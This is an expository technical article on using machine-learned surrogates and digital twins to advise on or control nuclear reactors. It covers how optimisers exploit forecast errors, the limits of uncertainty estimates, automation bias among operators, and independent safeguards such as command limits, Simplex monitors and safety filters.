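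Encryption and authentication protect messages on their way to the twin, but they do not help if a reading was false before the equipment encrypted it. The PUR-1 team also trained a set of decision trees on reactor signals and computer-network data, and found that the trees could distinguish normal operation, ordinary abnormal events and cyberattacks. Using both kinds of data helps because an attacker would have to make them consistent with each other. A second program identifies the signals that contributed most to an alarm, which could help staff decide which instrument to check first.

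### A controller that exploits the surrogate's errors

A predictive controller compares forecasts for many actions. Each forecast contains some error, and the controller is more likely to choose an action if the error makes it look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where people who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average.

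Suppose 100 candidate actions are equally good, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The controller then simply chooses the action with the most flattering error. On average, it looks better than it is by

$$E\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{100})\right] \approx 2.5\,s$$

where each ε is the error for one action. With 10 candidates the overestimate is about 1.5s, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2s. The surrogate can be right on average for every action and still be wrong about the action that the controller applies.

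For example, if all 100 rod movements would bring the fuel to 600 °C and s is 4 °C, the forecast for the chosen movement would be about 590 °C. If the limit were 595 °C, the controller would exceed it by 5 °C while forecasting a 5 °C margin.

The 100 actions in this example are equally good, so the controller's choice among them does no harm, and all the harm comes from the false margin. The choice becomes harmful when the surrogate is less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 90 of the actions are familiar, with errors of standard deviation s, and ten are unfamiliar, with errors five times as large. The controller will pick one of the ten about 97% of the time, because large errors produce the most favourable forecasts. Even if those ten were actually worse by 2s, it would still pick one of them almost nine times in ten. An optimising controller therefore tends to steer the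 plant toward conditions where its model is least reliable.

Two features of real control problems reduce the effect. First, similar rod movements usually have similar errors, and an error common to every action does not change their ranking. If the errors of any two actions were correlated at 0.75, the overestimate for 100 equally good actions would fall by half, to about 1.25s. Second, real actions differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate that with three options the overestimate is 0.85s when all are equally good, 0.54s when their true values are 1s apart, and 0.07s when they are 3s apart.

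The effect may therefore be small in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares forecast and actual results for a learned predictive controller that swings up a simulated two-link pendulum. The differences were small over ten test runs with each of three trained versions. The researchers think this is because the controller looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, and they say models of other tasks may be less accurate. The result may not apply to a reactor twin that plans hours of operation, because forecast errors have more time to build up.

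A controller trained by reinforcement learning can exploit errors in its simulator. During training, it may try many thousands of strategies and keep one that works only because the simulator is wrong. It would then score excellently in simulation but perform poorly on the reactor.

Designers can limit the search to actions near the training data, or recheck the chosen action with a better model. Beja-Battais and colleagues kept the final optimisation on the full plant model partly because they had no guarantee for the surrogate in complex cases. Their mathematical result on the surrogate's plans assumes an error bound that holds for every command the optimiser could choose, so a low average error is not enough.

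*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes another remedy, a Bayesian correction that gives less weight to unreliable forecasts. If the actions' true values have a standard deviation of s, the correction reduces a familiar action's forecast advantage to half and an unfamiliar action's to about a twenty-sixth, so a large error no longer makes an unfamiliar action look best. But applying the correction requires knowing how unreliable each forecast is.

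### Estimating the surrogate's own error

Most methods for judging a forecast's reliability measure how unusual the inputs are or how much several models disagree. Lawal and colleagues compared such methods by having each produce intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals from some of the main methods contained the true value, averaged over the seven datasets.

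| Method | Familiar conditions | Mild change | Severe change | Interval width after severe change, as a share of the data's full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Group of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal prediction, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
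| Weighted conformal prediction, which can decline to answer | 96% | 95% | 88% of the cases it answered | 36% |

Severe changes included ship speeds above the training range and an engine fault missing from the training data. Very different methods showed the same pattern, so the study is good evidence that success in familiar conditions poorly predicts success in unfamiliar ones. The exact percentages would differ for a reactor.

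Gaussian-process variance measures distance from the training runs, on a scale set by the kernel. It is calculated from the rod heights in those runs, and the values of k found there affect it only if engineers used them to choose the kernel. With PUR-1's default kernel and a single training run 5 centimetres away, the standard deviation is 80% of its maximum if the kernel's length scale, σ, is 5 centimetres, but 47% if σ is 10 centimetres. The method assumes that the kernel correctly describes how quickly k changes, even where there are no data to check it.

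Lawal and colleagues found that the choice of kernel strongly affects the intervals. For ship engines at unfamiliar speeds, one kernel gave intervals that always contained the true value but were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of the data. Choosing kernels by their results on familiar data lowered coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals, to 80%. For the highly glazed buildings, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. PUR-1's operators can choose among three kernels whose R² scores all lie between 0.99 and 1, but they can't tell from those scores which kernel gives a trustworthy variance outside the training data.

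**Disagreement among several networks** can reveal an error only if networks trained from different random starting points give different answers when they are wrong. They often do, but networks trained on the same faulty code can agree on the same wrong answer. In the severe tests, the intervals of the five networks were generally wider where the errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65, but they were far too narrow and contained the true value only 60% of the time. A designer could reasonably use disagreement as a signal to move the rods more slowly or ask for help, but not as a bound on the error.

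Checking the **distance from the training data** requires no second model. Software can measure how far the present inputs are from the nearest training run, or use a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Both methods assume that the inputs include everything that matters and that nearby conditions have similar errors. A changed core arrangement breaks the first assumption if rod heights are the only inputs. The large errors beside PUR-1's control rods give reason to doubt the second, because the flux map can be accurate in one cell and poor in another for the same rod heights.

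### Conformal prediction and why control breaks its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to build an interval. Suppose engineers set aside 99 runs that played no part in training and rank the surrogate's errors on them from smallest to largest. Let q be the 95th error in the list. If a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance that it is no larger than q is 95%, so

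$$P\left(\hat{y}-q \le y \le \hat{y}+q\right) \ge 0.95$$

where ŷ is the prediction and y is the true value. This holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, which makes the method very attractive for neural networks.

The argument depends on exchangeability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) explains that the order of the cases must not affect their probability. The new case must be interchangeable with the 99 old ones.

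Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across inputs. Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026), in *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, note that no finite set of test runs can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input. The intervals could almost always contain the true flux in the middle of a core but contain it much less often beside a control rod.

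Feedback breaks exchangeability because the surrogate's earlier outputs help determine which conditions it meets next. Optimisation adds to the problem. Suppose engineers test the surrogate on randomly chosen actions and find a temperature margin that is large enough 95% of the time. In the example with 100 equally good actions, the controller picks the one whose forecast is most flattering. The margin is large enough for that action only if it is large enough for all 100, and the chance of that is

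$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. The engineers' calculation was correct for a random action, but the controller did not choose at random.

Drift breaks the assumption more gradually. As fuel burns up and sensors age, the plant changes, so new errors arise under different conditions from those in the test runs, and q goes out of date.

A poor choice of calibration data can make a twin's prediction intervals unreliable even before the plant changes. Readings taken a second apart in the same run are nearly identical, so a surrogate trained on one will look unrealistically accurate when tested on the next. Lawal and colleagues measured this effect in aircraft engine records. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, fixed-width intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on new engines. That fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst group, when they instead set aside random readings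 from engines the model had already seen. Engineers calibrating a reactor twin should therefore set aside whole operating runs.

Statisticians have developed partial fixes. One of them, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to test runs that resemble present conditions and produces no prediction interval when there are too few such runs. Under severe change, it produced none 85% of the time on average. Withholding an interval is reasonable in unfamiliar conditions, but some other part of the plant then has to take over. When Lawal and colleagues applied the method to concrete older than any in the training data, it produced an interval only 3% of the time, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

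The test was also easier than live use, because the researchers trained the method's classifier with all the new inputs available at once, while a live twin entering an unfamiliar transient has received only the first few.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes another repair, adaptive conformal inference, which is designed for conditions that change over time in unknown ways. It widens the intervals after they miss the true value and narrows them after they contain it. PUR-1 measures power every second, so a twin there could use the method for power forecasts, but not for the flux map or fuel temperature, because no live measurement shows whether those intervals contained the true value. The method's guarantee also applies only to the average over a long period, so misses could still cluster at the start of a transient.

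### Tests on nuclear surrogates

Conformal prediction is new to nuclear engineering. The 2025 review of uncertainty methods reported no known earlier use in the field, but Nichols and colleagues (2026) cite several, including work on steam bubbles in coolant and on swelling.

Nichols and colleagues' own test used 10,000 simulations of a single fuel pin, each with different amounts of 90 nuclides. Their surrogates predict how strongly those nuclides interact with neutrons, with average errors from about 0.1% to 1%. The team left each surrogate unchanged and added two small networks, one to estimate the surrogate's error and the other the random noise in the original simulation. Together, these estimates widen the interval for difficult cases and narrow it for easy ones.

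The method produced much narrower intervals at the same coverage. When the true value fell outside an interval, it was much closer to the edge. The second result matters most for control, since a small miss may still lie within a safety margin. But the 1,500 test cases came from the same set of simulations as the training data, so the experiment shows only how well the method works in familiar conditions.

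*Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) applies conformal prediction to neural operators that estimate conditions where there are no sensors. The method runs the same network many times with different parts switched off and uses the spread of the answers to set the width of the uncertainty interval at each location. A reactor twin could map these widths to show an operator where its estimates are weak. The method assumes that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, so a twin would need a separate way to detect that conditions had changed.

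There is even less evidence about whole controllers under abnormal conditions. The high success rate in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* comes only from simulations of normal operation. The researchers say they have not yet dealt with abnormal operation, sensor faults or uncertainty estimates, and they present the controller as one part of a system that would include separate monitoring.

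The salt-cooled reactor study included an abnormal event, but only in simulation and with a surrogate retrained for it. The gold-foil comparison at PUR-1 is stronger evidence because it used a real core. It revealed a much larger error in the flux surrogate than the tests against the parent code had shown. The team found this error only by irradiating foils and measuring them afterwards, and a live twin has no such measurement.

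The blind exercises at Idaho State University's reactor came closer to a live test of detection, but the software monitored the reactor's data for changes. Detecting an error in a surrogate is a harder task when no sensor measures what the surrogate predicts.

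## The twin as adviser to operators

If a twin only gives advice, an operator has a chance to catch an error that the software missed. That chance depends partly on the kind of advice, because some kinds are far easier for operators to check than others.

### Four kinds of guidance

A twin can show operators an estimate of a quantity that no sensor measures, such as the temperature in the middle of the fuel. They can't check this estimate directly but can see whether it fits nearby measurements. If the estimated fuel temperature keeps climbing while the coolant's flow and temperature stay constant, something is probably wrong. This check could reveal a large error but probably not an estimate that is 20 °C too low.

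A forecast of what a proposed action would do is easier to check, but only after the operator takes the action. Theos and colleagues aimed to forecast up to 10 seconds ahead at PUR-1, so an operator there soon finds out whether a forecast was right. Routine rod movements therefore provide many small tests of the twin, but they are weak evidence of how well it forecasts the effects of rare emergency actions. Forecasts for rejected actions can't be checked this way because those actions are never taken.

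People can often check a twin's fault diagnosis by inspecting the equipment. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, software from Argonne National Laboratory. The software compares live plant data with a twin's simulation of normal behaviour and uses automated reasoning to find a fault that would explain any mismatch. A language model then explains the fault in plain words. If the diagnosis is a faulty pump, the operator can look at the pump's own instruments or send someone to inspect it.

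Recommendations are the hardest to check because each one depends on an estimate of the plant's current state, a forecast for every option and a choice about what matters most. The operator can confirm that the recommended action breaks no procedure, but would also have to evaluate the alternatives to confirm that it is the best one.

### The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System

North Carolina State University's Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System (NAMAC) combines all four kinds of guidance. Lin, Athe and colleagues tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a former US test reactor cooled by liquid sodium (*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, 2020).

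In the test, one of the reactor's two main pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. Less sodium flows through the core and the fuel heats up. NAMAC can recommend speeding up the other pump or scramming the reactor. It works in five steps:

1. Diagnosis: a small neural network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from the sodium temperature at three places.
2. Options: the software lists possible actions. Each combines a new speed for the healthy pump with the fuel temperature at which the pump should start to speed up.
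3. Forecast: a second neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each action would lead to.
4. Choice: the software calculates each action's safety margin and recommends the action with the largest. If no action keeps the fuel below its limit, it recommends a scram.
5. Discrepancy check: after the action, the software compares the diagnosed fuel temperature with the forecast. If they differ too much, it recommends a scram.

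The margin for action i is

$$S_i = T_{\text{limit}} - \max T_i$$

where max T<sub>i</sub> is the forecast peak and the researchers set T<sub>limit</sub> at 685 °C. They trained both networks on 1,024 simulated accidents lasting 200 seconds each.

Ten seconds after the pump began to slow, NAMAC recommended immediately running the other pump at 150% of its normal speed. It forecast a peak fuel temperature of 664.1 °C. The simulated fuel reached 655.5 °C, so the forecast was 8.6 °C too high, an error on the safe side. When nobody acted, the fuel reached 698.8 °C.

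This result shows that the five steps can work together, but the test was easy in several ways. The researchers used the same physics code to train the networks and to simulate the reactor. They assumed nearly perfect sensors and paused the simulated reactor while NAMAC calculated. They also compared the advice only with doing nothing, whereas a trained crew would probably follow a procedure or scram the reactor.

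The team then changed how fast the failing pump slowed. At the rate used in training, NAMAC always predicted correctly whether the fuel would stay below its limit. When the pump slowed more gradually, NAMAC sometimes predicted that a safe outcome would be unsafe. When the pump slowed faster, NAMAC made the more dangerous mistake in a significant share of cases, predicting a safe outcome when the fuel exceeded its limit.

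The researchers left the discrepancy check out of these tests, but they state that it would detect the dangerous cases and recommend a scram. However, no sensor measures the fuel temperature, so the check compares two networks that were trained on the same simulations and could share an error. The check also works only after the operator has followed the bad advice.

*Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (Athe, Lin and Dinh, 2024) describes a rule that can act earlier. If any measured quantity is outside its range in the training data, such as 380 to 389 °C for the sodium below the core or 480 to 580 °C for the sodium above it, the software warns the operator and recommends a scram. The rule is simple and worth having, but if a pump slows unusually fast, all the sodium temperatures may still be within their ranges during the first few seconds, when the operator needs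 the advice.

Athe and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 on the rules to act as the checker, but it tended to give the same scram warning whatever the reading was, and it usually gave wrong limits when asked for them. A checker that always warns would pass any test that used only bad readings. Newer models may do much better, but comparing a reading with two limits takes one line of ordinary code, which engineers can verify completely.

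### PUR-1's panel and language-model assistant

An operator can use PUR-1's twin to forecast the effects of a planned rod movement, or to find rod movements that would reach a target, such as a power level. Several movements usually can, so the twin ranks them by a chosen objective, such as using less fuel, and the recommendation appears on the panel.

Operators can also change the model behind a result, for example by replacing the default neutron code with another. Comparing the two results gives them a limited check, because both codes may contain the same mistake.

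The assistant is a language model that searches the reactor's logs, technical specifications and operating procedures, along with past and live data. Theos and colleagues added it because people absorb information slowly, at about 10 bits a second by an estimate the paper cites. The assistant shows an answer, the passages it found and a record of its reasoning steps. In the paper's example, an operator asks about the conditions that trigger an interlock.

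For that question, the passages are the most useful part because the operator can read the rule itself. The reasoning record is weaker support because the language model writes it too and may leave out what determined the answer. Questions about the reactor's present state are harder to check because no document contains the answer.

The paper reports the accuracy and speed of the twin's models, but not whether operators made better decisions with the panel or noticed when its advice was wrong.

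### Texas A&M's virtual and physical testbeds

Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, a language-model assistant connected to a physics-based simulation of an advanced reactor. The assistant is meant to explain what the reactor is doing and suggest what to do next. Many of the reactors it is intended for do not exist yet, so its developer, Zavier Ndum Ndum, calls the system a virtual testbed. The simulation is a digital model in the sense used here because it has no plant to follow. According to Ndum, safety comes from keeping people involved in decisions, but the university's account reports no test of how well people catch the assistant's mistakes.

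*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical testbed in the same department. Electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts replace the nuclear fuel, and three connected loops carry the heat away. The operator's screen shows live readings on the left and the predicted result of a proposed power change on the right. Below them, the operator can type questions to GPT-4o, such as whether it is safe to raise power.

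In one demonstration, the predicted heater power was 5,332 watts and the true value was 5,000. The prediction for electric power was much worse, at 1,096 watts instead of 1,889. An operator could have found this error without another sensor. The testbed generates no electricity, so the researchers count 45% of the heat reaching the third loop as electric power. The predicted heat in that loop was therefore

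$$\frac{1{,}096}{0.45} \approx 2{,}436 \text{ watts}$$

or 46% of the predicted heater power. The true values give 84%. In steady operation most of the heat should reach the third loop, so a prediction that loses more than half of it deserves suspicion. Software could make this comparison automatically and display a warning.

The twin also predicted temperatures that were typically 2 to 4 °C too low. For an upper temperature limit, this bias reduces the safety margin, because the operator would think the plant was cooler than it was. Lim and colleagues, however, call the bias conservative and say it improves safety margins. They suggest that operators could learn to correct for the twin's known biases, but an operator can easily forget to do so in an emergency, and the biases may be different then.

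### Does a human in the loop make the twin safe?

Regulations restrict who may operate a reactor's controls, so a twin's advice normally has to pass through a trained person before it affects the plant. The argument for relying on the operator is that a bad recommendation then does harm only if the operator accepts it. This protects the plant if the operator has time to check the advice, information that does not come from the twin, the skill to judge the advice and the willingness to disagree with it.

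The best test of a twin as an adviser would give licensed operators some wrong advice in a control-room simulator. No such results are available for NAMAC, PUR-1 or AROMA-GPT, so the evidence has to come from studies of students, doctors, soldiers and paid online workers. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

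The NAMAC test left very little time to review a recommendation. If nobody acted, the fuel temperature peaked about 44 seconds after the recommendation and passed the limit before that. An operator could probably confirm in that time that a pump was slowing, but could hardly evaluate the alternatives. The forecast also assumed immediate action, so it became less accurate with each second spent checking. A plan for a day of power changes is much easier to review.

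Operators need time to check the twin's advice, but experiments do not show that more time reliably keeps people from accepting advice unchecked. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

According to Purdue Engineering Review's *Digital twins can strengthen case for nuclear energy* (2024), the PUR-1 twin is meant to receive everything the operator sees, including alarms. This helps the twin give relevant advice, but a false reading could mislead both the twin and the operator. Checking that reading independently requires an instrument that the twin does not use, or a person who can inspect the equipment.

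*In Automation We Trust* (2020) cites the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. An altimeter failed, and over-reliance on automation may have contributed to the crash. Accidents like this are one reason to worry about operators losing situation awareness, an accurate picture of what a system is doing and what it will do next. The PUR-1 and Texas A&M teams both expect their displays to improve situation awareness, but so far they base this on what the displays contain, not on measurements of operators.

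In Texas A&M University's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), Yang Liu, who supervises Ndum's work, says that a tool for searching NRC documents does the reading, "and you just need to verify." That is reasonable for a document, because the reader can open it and find the passage, but an operator has no such source for checking a forecast of fuel temperature.

Skill helps, but experience does not protect completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnoses when a computer disagreed. Changing a diagnosis is sometimes right, so this alone does not show that they made more mistakes. The paper also describes the wider evidence on inexperience as inconclusive.

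*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the closest test to a reactor control room, an experiment in which 32 graduate students used software that helped identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had to pass a qualification test first, so they are a reasonable substitute for new operators but not for a crew with years of practice. Even experienced operators could lose the habit of judging a situation for themselves if they relied on a twin every day, so they would need regular practice without it.

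**Willingness to disagree** has the most experimental evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI. The task was simple, though, and mistakes had no serious consequences.

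Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they work on tasks from their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and where similar studies did find bias, it was much weaker. This is encouraging for reactor operators, who have strong reasons to care about the outcome. But according to the survey, most of the studies that found bias used prediction tasks, which are difficult and can increase the bias. Operators also have to judge predictions when they use a twin's forecasts and recommendations.

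Trained people can follow an automated system's wrong advice even when the stakes are high and they have the authority to reject it. In 2003, US Army crews using Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the crews had the final decision but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems, in a culture of "trusting the system without question." Because this evidence comes from wartime accidents and not a controlled experiment, it cannot show how often such errors happen.

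Refusing good advice can also cause harm. In the NAMAC simulation, ignoring the recommendation took the fuel past its limit. Kraev (2024) reports in *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators* that regulators in the UK, the US and Canada have called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. Operators can strike that balance only if they know when the twin is likely to be wrong.

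The four conditions therefore hold better in some situations than in others. Operator review is a real safeguard when an experienced operator uses independent instruments to check a slow change, but a much weaker one when the operator has less than a minute to judge an estimate of something no sensor measures.

### Why a more reliable twin may get less scrutiny

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. If operators catch 90% of the dangerous ones, one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If they catch only 50%, five in 10,000 do. With p as the share of recommendations that are dangerous and c as the share of those that operators catch, the share that gets through is

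$$p(1-c)$$

Improving the twin lowers p, but it may also lower c. The table shows some possible combinations.

| Dangerous recommendations | Operators catch | Get through, per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 70% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 1 |

Making the twin twice as reliable would increase the risk if operators then caught 70% of its errors instead of 90%. Making it ten times as reliable would reduce the risk unless operators stopped catching errors altogether, in which case the risk would be the same as with the original twin and operators who caught 90% of its errors.

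The catch rate will probably fall. *In Automation We Trust* cites research showing that people adjust their trust according to whether past recommendations were valid. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year and receives one recommendation an hour would see a dangerous one about every six months. If the twin were ten times as reliable, the interval would be about five years.

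Operators also learn from their own mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 1% of a twin's good recommendations and catch 90% of its dangerous ones. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one rejection in 12 is correct. If a better twin makes only one dangerous recommendation in 10,000, about one rejection in 112 is correct. Nearly every rejection of the better twin's advice would be a mistake, so an operator could reasonably learn to stop rejecting it.

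The catch rate also depends on why the advice is wrong, so an owner cannot use a single rate for every kind of failure. If half of the dangerous recommendations came from false readings that also appeared on the operators' instruments, operators might catch none of those. Even if they caught 90% of the rest, the overall catch rate would be 45%, and 5.5 recommendations in 10,000 would get through.

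Training can counter part of this effect. Instructors could include wrong advice in simulator exercises far more often than it occurs at the plant, so that operators keep practising how to recognise it. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias.

### What the display should show

A display can make checking easier for an operator, but it cannot provide more time or another sensor. The evidence for most display features comes from how twins fail, and much less from experiments with operators.

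The display should show the age of the data beside each result. At PUR-1, the slow temperature forecast can appear beside an up-to-date power estimate, and an operator who has just moved a rod needs to know that the forecast does not account for the movement. The twin's data store already records when each reading was taken, so adding this should be fairly easy.

The display should also show uncertainty. Theos and colleagues require this of a nuclear twin because operators need to know how certain a result is before they can trust it. In the NAMAC test, the recommended action had a forecast margin of 20.9 °C, which is less reassuring because the diagnosis network's error reached 13 °C in the same test, compared with a typical error of 1.4 °C in training. An uncertainty interval can also mislead if engineers tested it only in familiar conditions, so the display should show the conditions in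 which it applies.

NAMAC's results are the best reason to show operators the validity domain, because its dangerous mistakes occurred when the pump slowed faster than in any training run. A green light for "all temperatures in range" could have falsely reassured operators. A better display would also compare the present event with the training runs, including how fast each quantity is changing.

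Reasons for a recommendation are useful if the operator can check them. The survey that found nine cases of automation bias covered studies of explainable AI, so explanations do not always stop people from relying too much on a system. A fluent explanation may make bad advice more convincing. It is safer to show the readings behind the advice, the relevant passage of a procedure and the next-best actions. NAMAC already calculates a margin for every action, so it could show the operator how close the recommended action is to the edge of the safe region.

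The experiment with 2,784 people also directly supports making it easy for operators to disagree with the twin. If accepting a recommendation takes one touch, rejecting it during an emergency should not require a written justification. The operator can explain the decision afterwards. PUR-1's forecasting procedure may also help, because operators must propose a rod movement, and so form their own plan, before they see the twin's prediction.

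## Independent protection behind the twin

If the operator accepts bad advice from a twin, or the twin moves the rods itself, the protection system can still shut the reactor down. This is the best argument for allowing a learned controller in a reactor.

### The case for relying on protection

A plant's safety case already allows for a malfunction in the ordinary controller or an operator pulling the wrong rod. If the protection system can handle the worst that either could do, it can handle a neural network that does the same thing. Engineers then only have to verify the protection system, which compares a few measurements with fixed limits, and don't have to explain the network's weights or bound its error in every condition.

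*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), supports part of this argument. It suggests using the simplest possible technology alongside AI so that unknown AI failures cannot cause harm. The July 2026 trial at PUR-1 followed this pattern, since Idaho National Laboratory left final authority with the reactor's own safety controls.

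The argument assumes that the controller and the protection system are independent, both physically and in their software. It also assumes that the protection system covers every hazard the controller can cause, acts in time, and uses limits that do not depend on the twin.

All four probably hold at PUR-1, where the twin moves one weak rod in a 12-kilowatt reactor and has no connection to the scram equipment. They are much harder to satisfy in a power reactor, where a learned controller might move the main control rods, pumps and valves.

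### Limits on commands

The simplest safeguard limits what any command can do. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* simulates a salt-cooled reactor whose rods can move no faster than 0.3075 millimetres a second, a speed that changes power by about 5% of full power a minute. If the protection system tripped at 110%, a controller that kept withdrawing the rods from full power would take about two minutes to get there. That is plenty of time for automatic equipment to respond, and possibly enough for an operator.

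But speed limits don't cap how far a rod can move. At 0.3075 millimetres a second, a rod can still travel 1.1 metres in an hour. Designers also need to limit the total reactivity available to the controller, for instance with a mechanical stop or a weak rod like PUR-1's. The rod drive or another device outside the twin should enforce both limits, because a fault in the twin's software could produce a bad command and disable a software limit at the same time.

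One-way data links protect the reactor's control and protection software from the twin. PUR-1 uses a data diode for this and sends the twin's commands to separate equipment. A twin that set targets for the plant's main controller would need some return path, so a diode alone would not be enough. Designers could tightly restrict that path, for example by sending only a single number, such as a reference temperature, through a simple device that rejects anything outside a fixed range.

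The semi-autonomous design that Chatzidakis describes for PUR-1 limits the software's actions in two ways. Fixed rules restrict which actions the software can consider. A learned model then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the software rules out any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint. Only the fixed rules still work if the forecasts are wrong.

### Simplex and safety filters

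Runtime assurance takes the plant's present state into account, unlike fixed command limits, which stay the same however close the plant is to danger. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

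The Simplex architecture lets engineers concentrate their proofs on the two simple parts, the fallback controller and the monitor. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) assigns safety and stability to these two parts and leaves performance to the complex controller. In a reactor, the fallback could be an ordinary PID controller that holds or reduces power.

A protection system is much like a Simplex monitor whose fallback is a scram. But a scram stops production and puts the plant through a sharp temperature change, so an owner would want a milder fallback to act first.

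Safety filters leave the learned controller in charge and alter its unsafe commands. One type is the reference governor, which the salt-cooled reactor study used to adjust power targets. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains the classical version, which chooses a point between the last approved target and the new request:

$$g_k = g_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r_k - g_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

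Here r<sub>k</sub> is the requested target, g<sub>k</sub> is the approved one, and κ is the largest fraction of the requested change that keeps the predicted response within every limit. If the approved power is 200 megawatts, the request is 250 and κ is 0.6, the plant receives a target of 230.

Suppose the twin's model is updated and now predicts that even 200 megawatts will break a limit. The classical governor can choose only targets between 200 and 250, so it cannot lower the target to 180. The paper therefore proposes a less restricted governor.

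Researchers have tried governors on simulated salt-cooled systems. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) adds one to a molten-salt loop that already has PID control, so an operator can switch the governor off and still control the plant. The governor can also change its limits at each step to allow for worn equipment, but if a twin estimated the wear, the limits would depend on the twin.

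A barrier filter works directly on the command. Let h be the distance to a limit, such as the number of degrees below a maximum temperature. The filter allows a command only if

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a plant 10 °C below its limit must still be at least 8 °C below it after the next cycle, then 6.4 °C, and so on. The plant can approach the limit only more and more slowly. If the requested command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

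The filter needs a model to predict h at the next cycle. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a version with a learned model on six simulated tasks, none of them nuclear. It worked on a drone, where h stayed positive. On two walking and running robots, the smallest h in each training episode averaged about −7.8 and −18.8, so the robots were far over their speed limits. The researchers concluded that the allowance for model error was so large for these robots that the filter's condition was always satisfied and the filter did nothing.

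An owner could easily miss such a failure, because the records would show no interventions whether the filter was broken or had received no unsafe commands. Engineers should therefore deliberately send the filter unsafe commands and check that it changes them.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) compare filters with Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs, and their commands can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids this, but the complex controller can operate only where engineers have shown that the fallback can recover. Their design for mobile robots enlarges this region by choosing among several fallback controllers, and it stayed safe when they injected faults.

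### One takeover, step by step

A monitor that waits until the plant reaches its limit will switch to the fallback too late. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies mobile-phone networks, distinguishes three nested regions. In the safe region, the plant is within its limits. In the smaller recoverable region, the fallback can also bring the plant back without breaking a limit. The monitor switches whenever the plant is outside the trigger region, which is no larger than the recoverable region. The paper calls it a common error to treat every safe state as recoverable.

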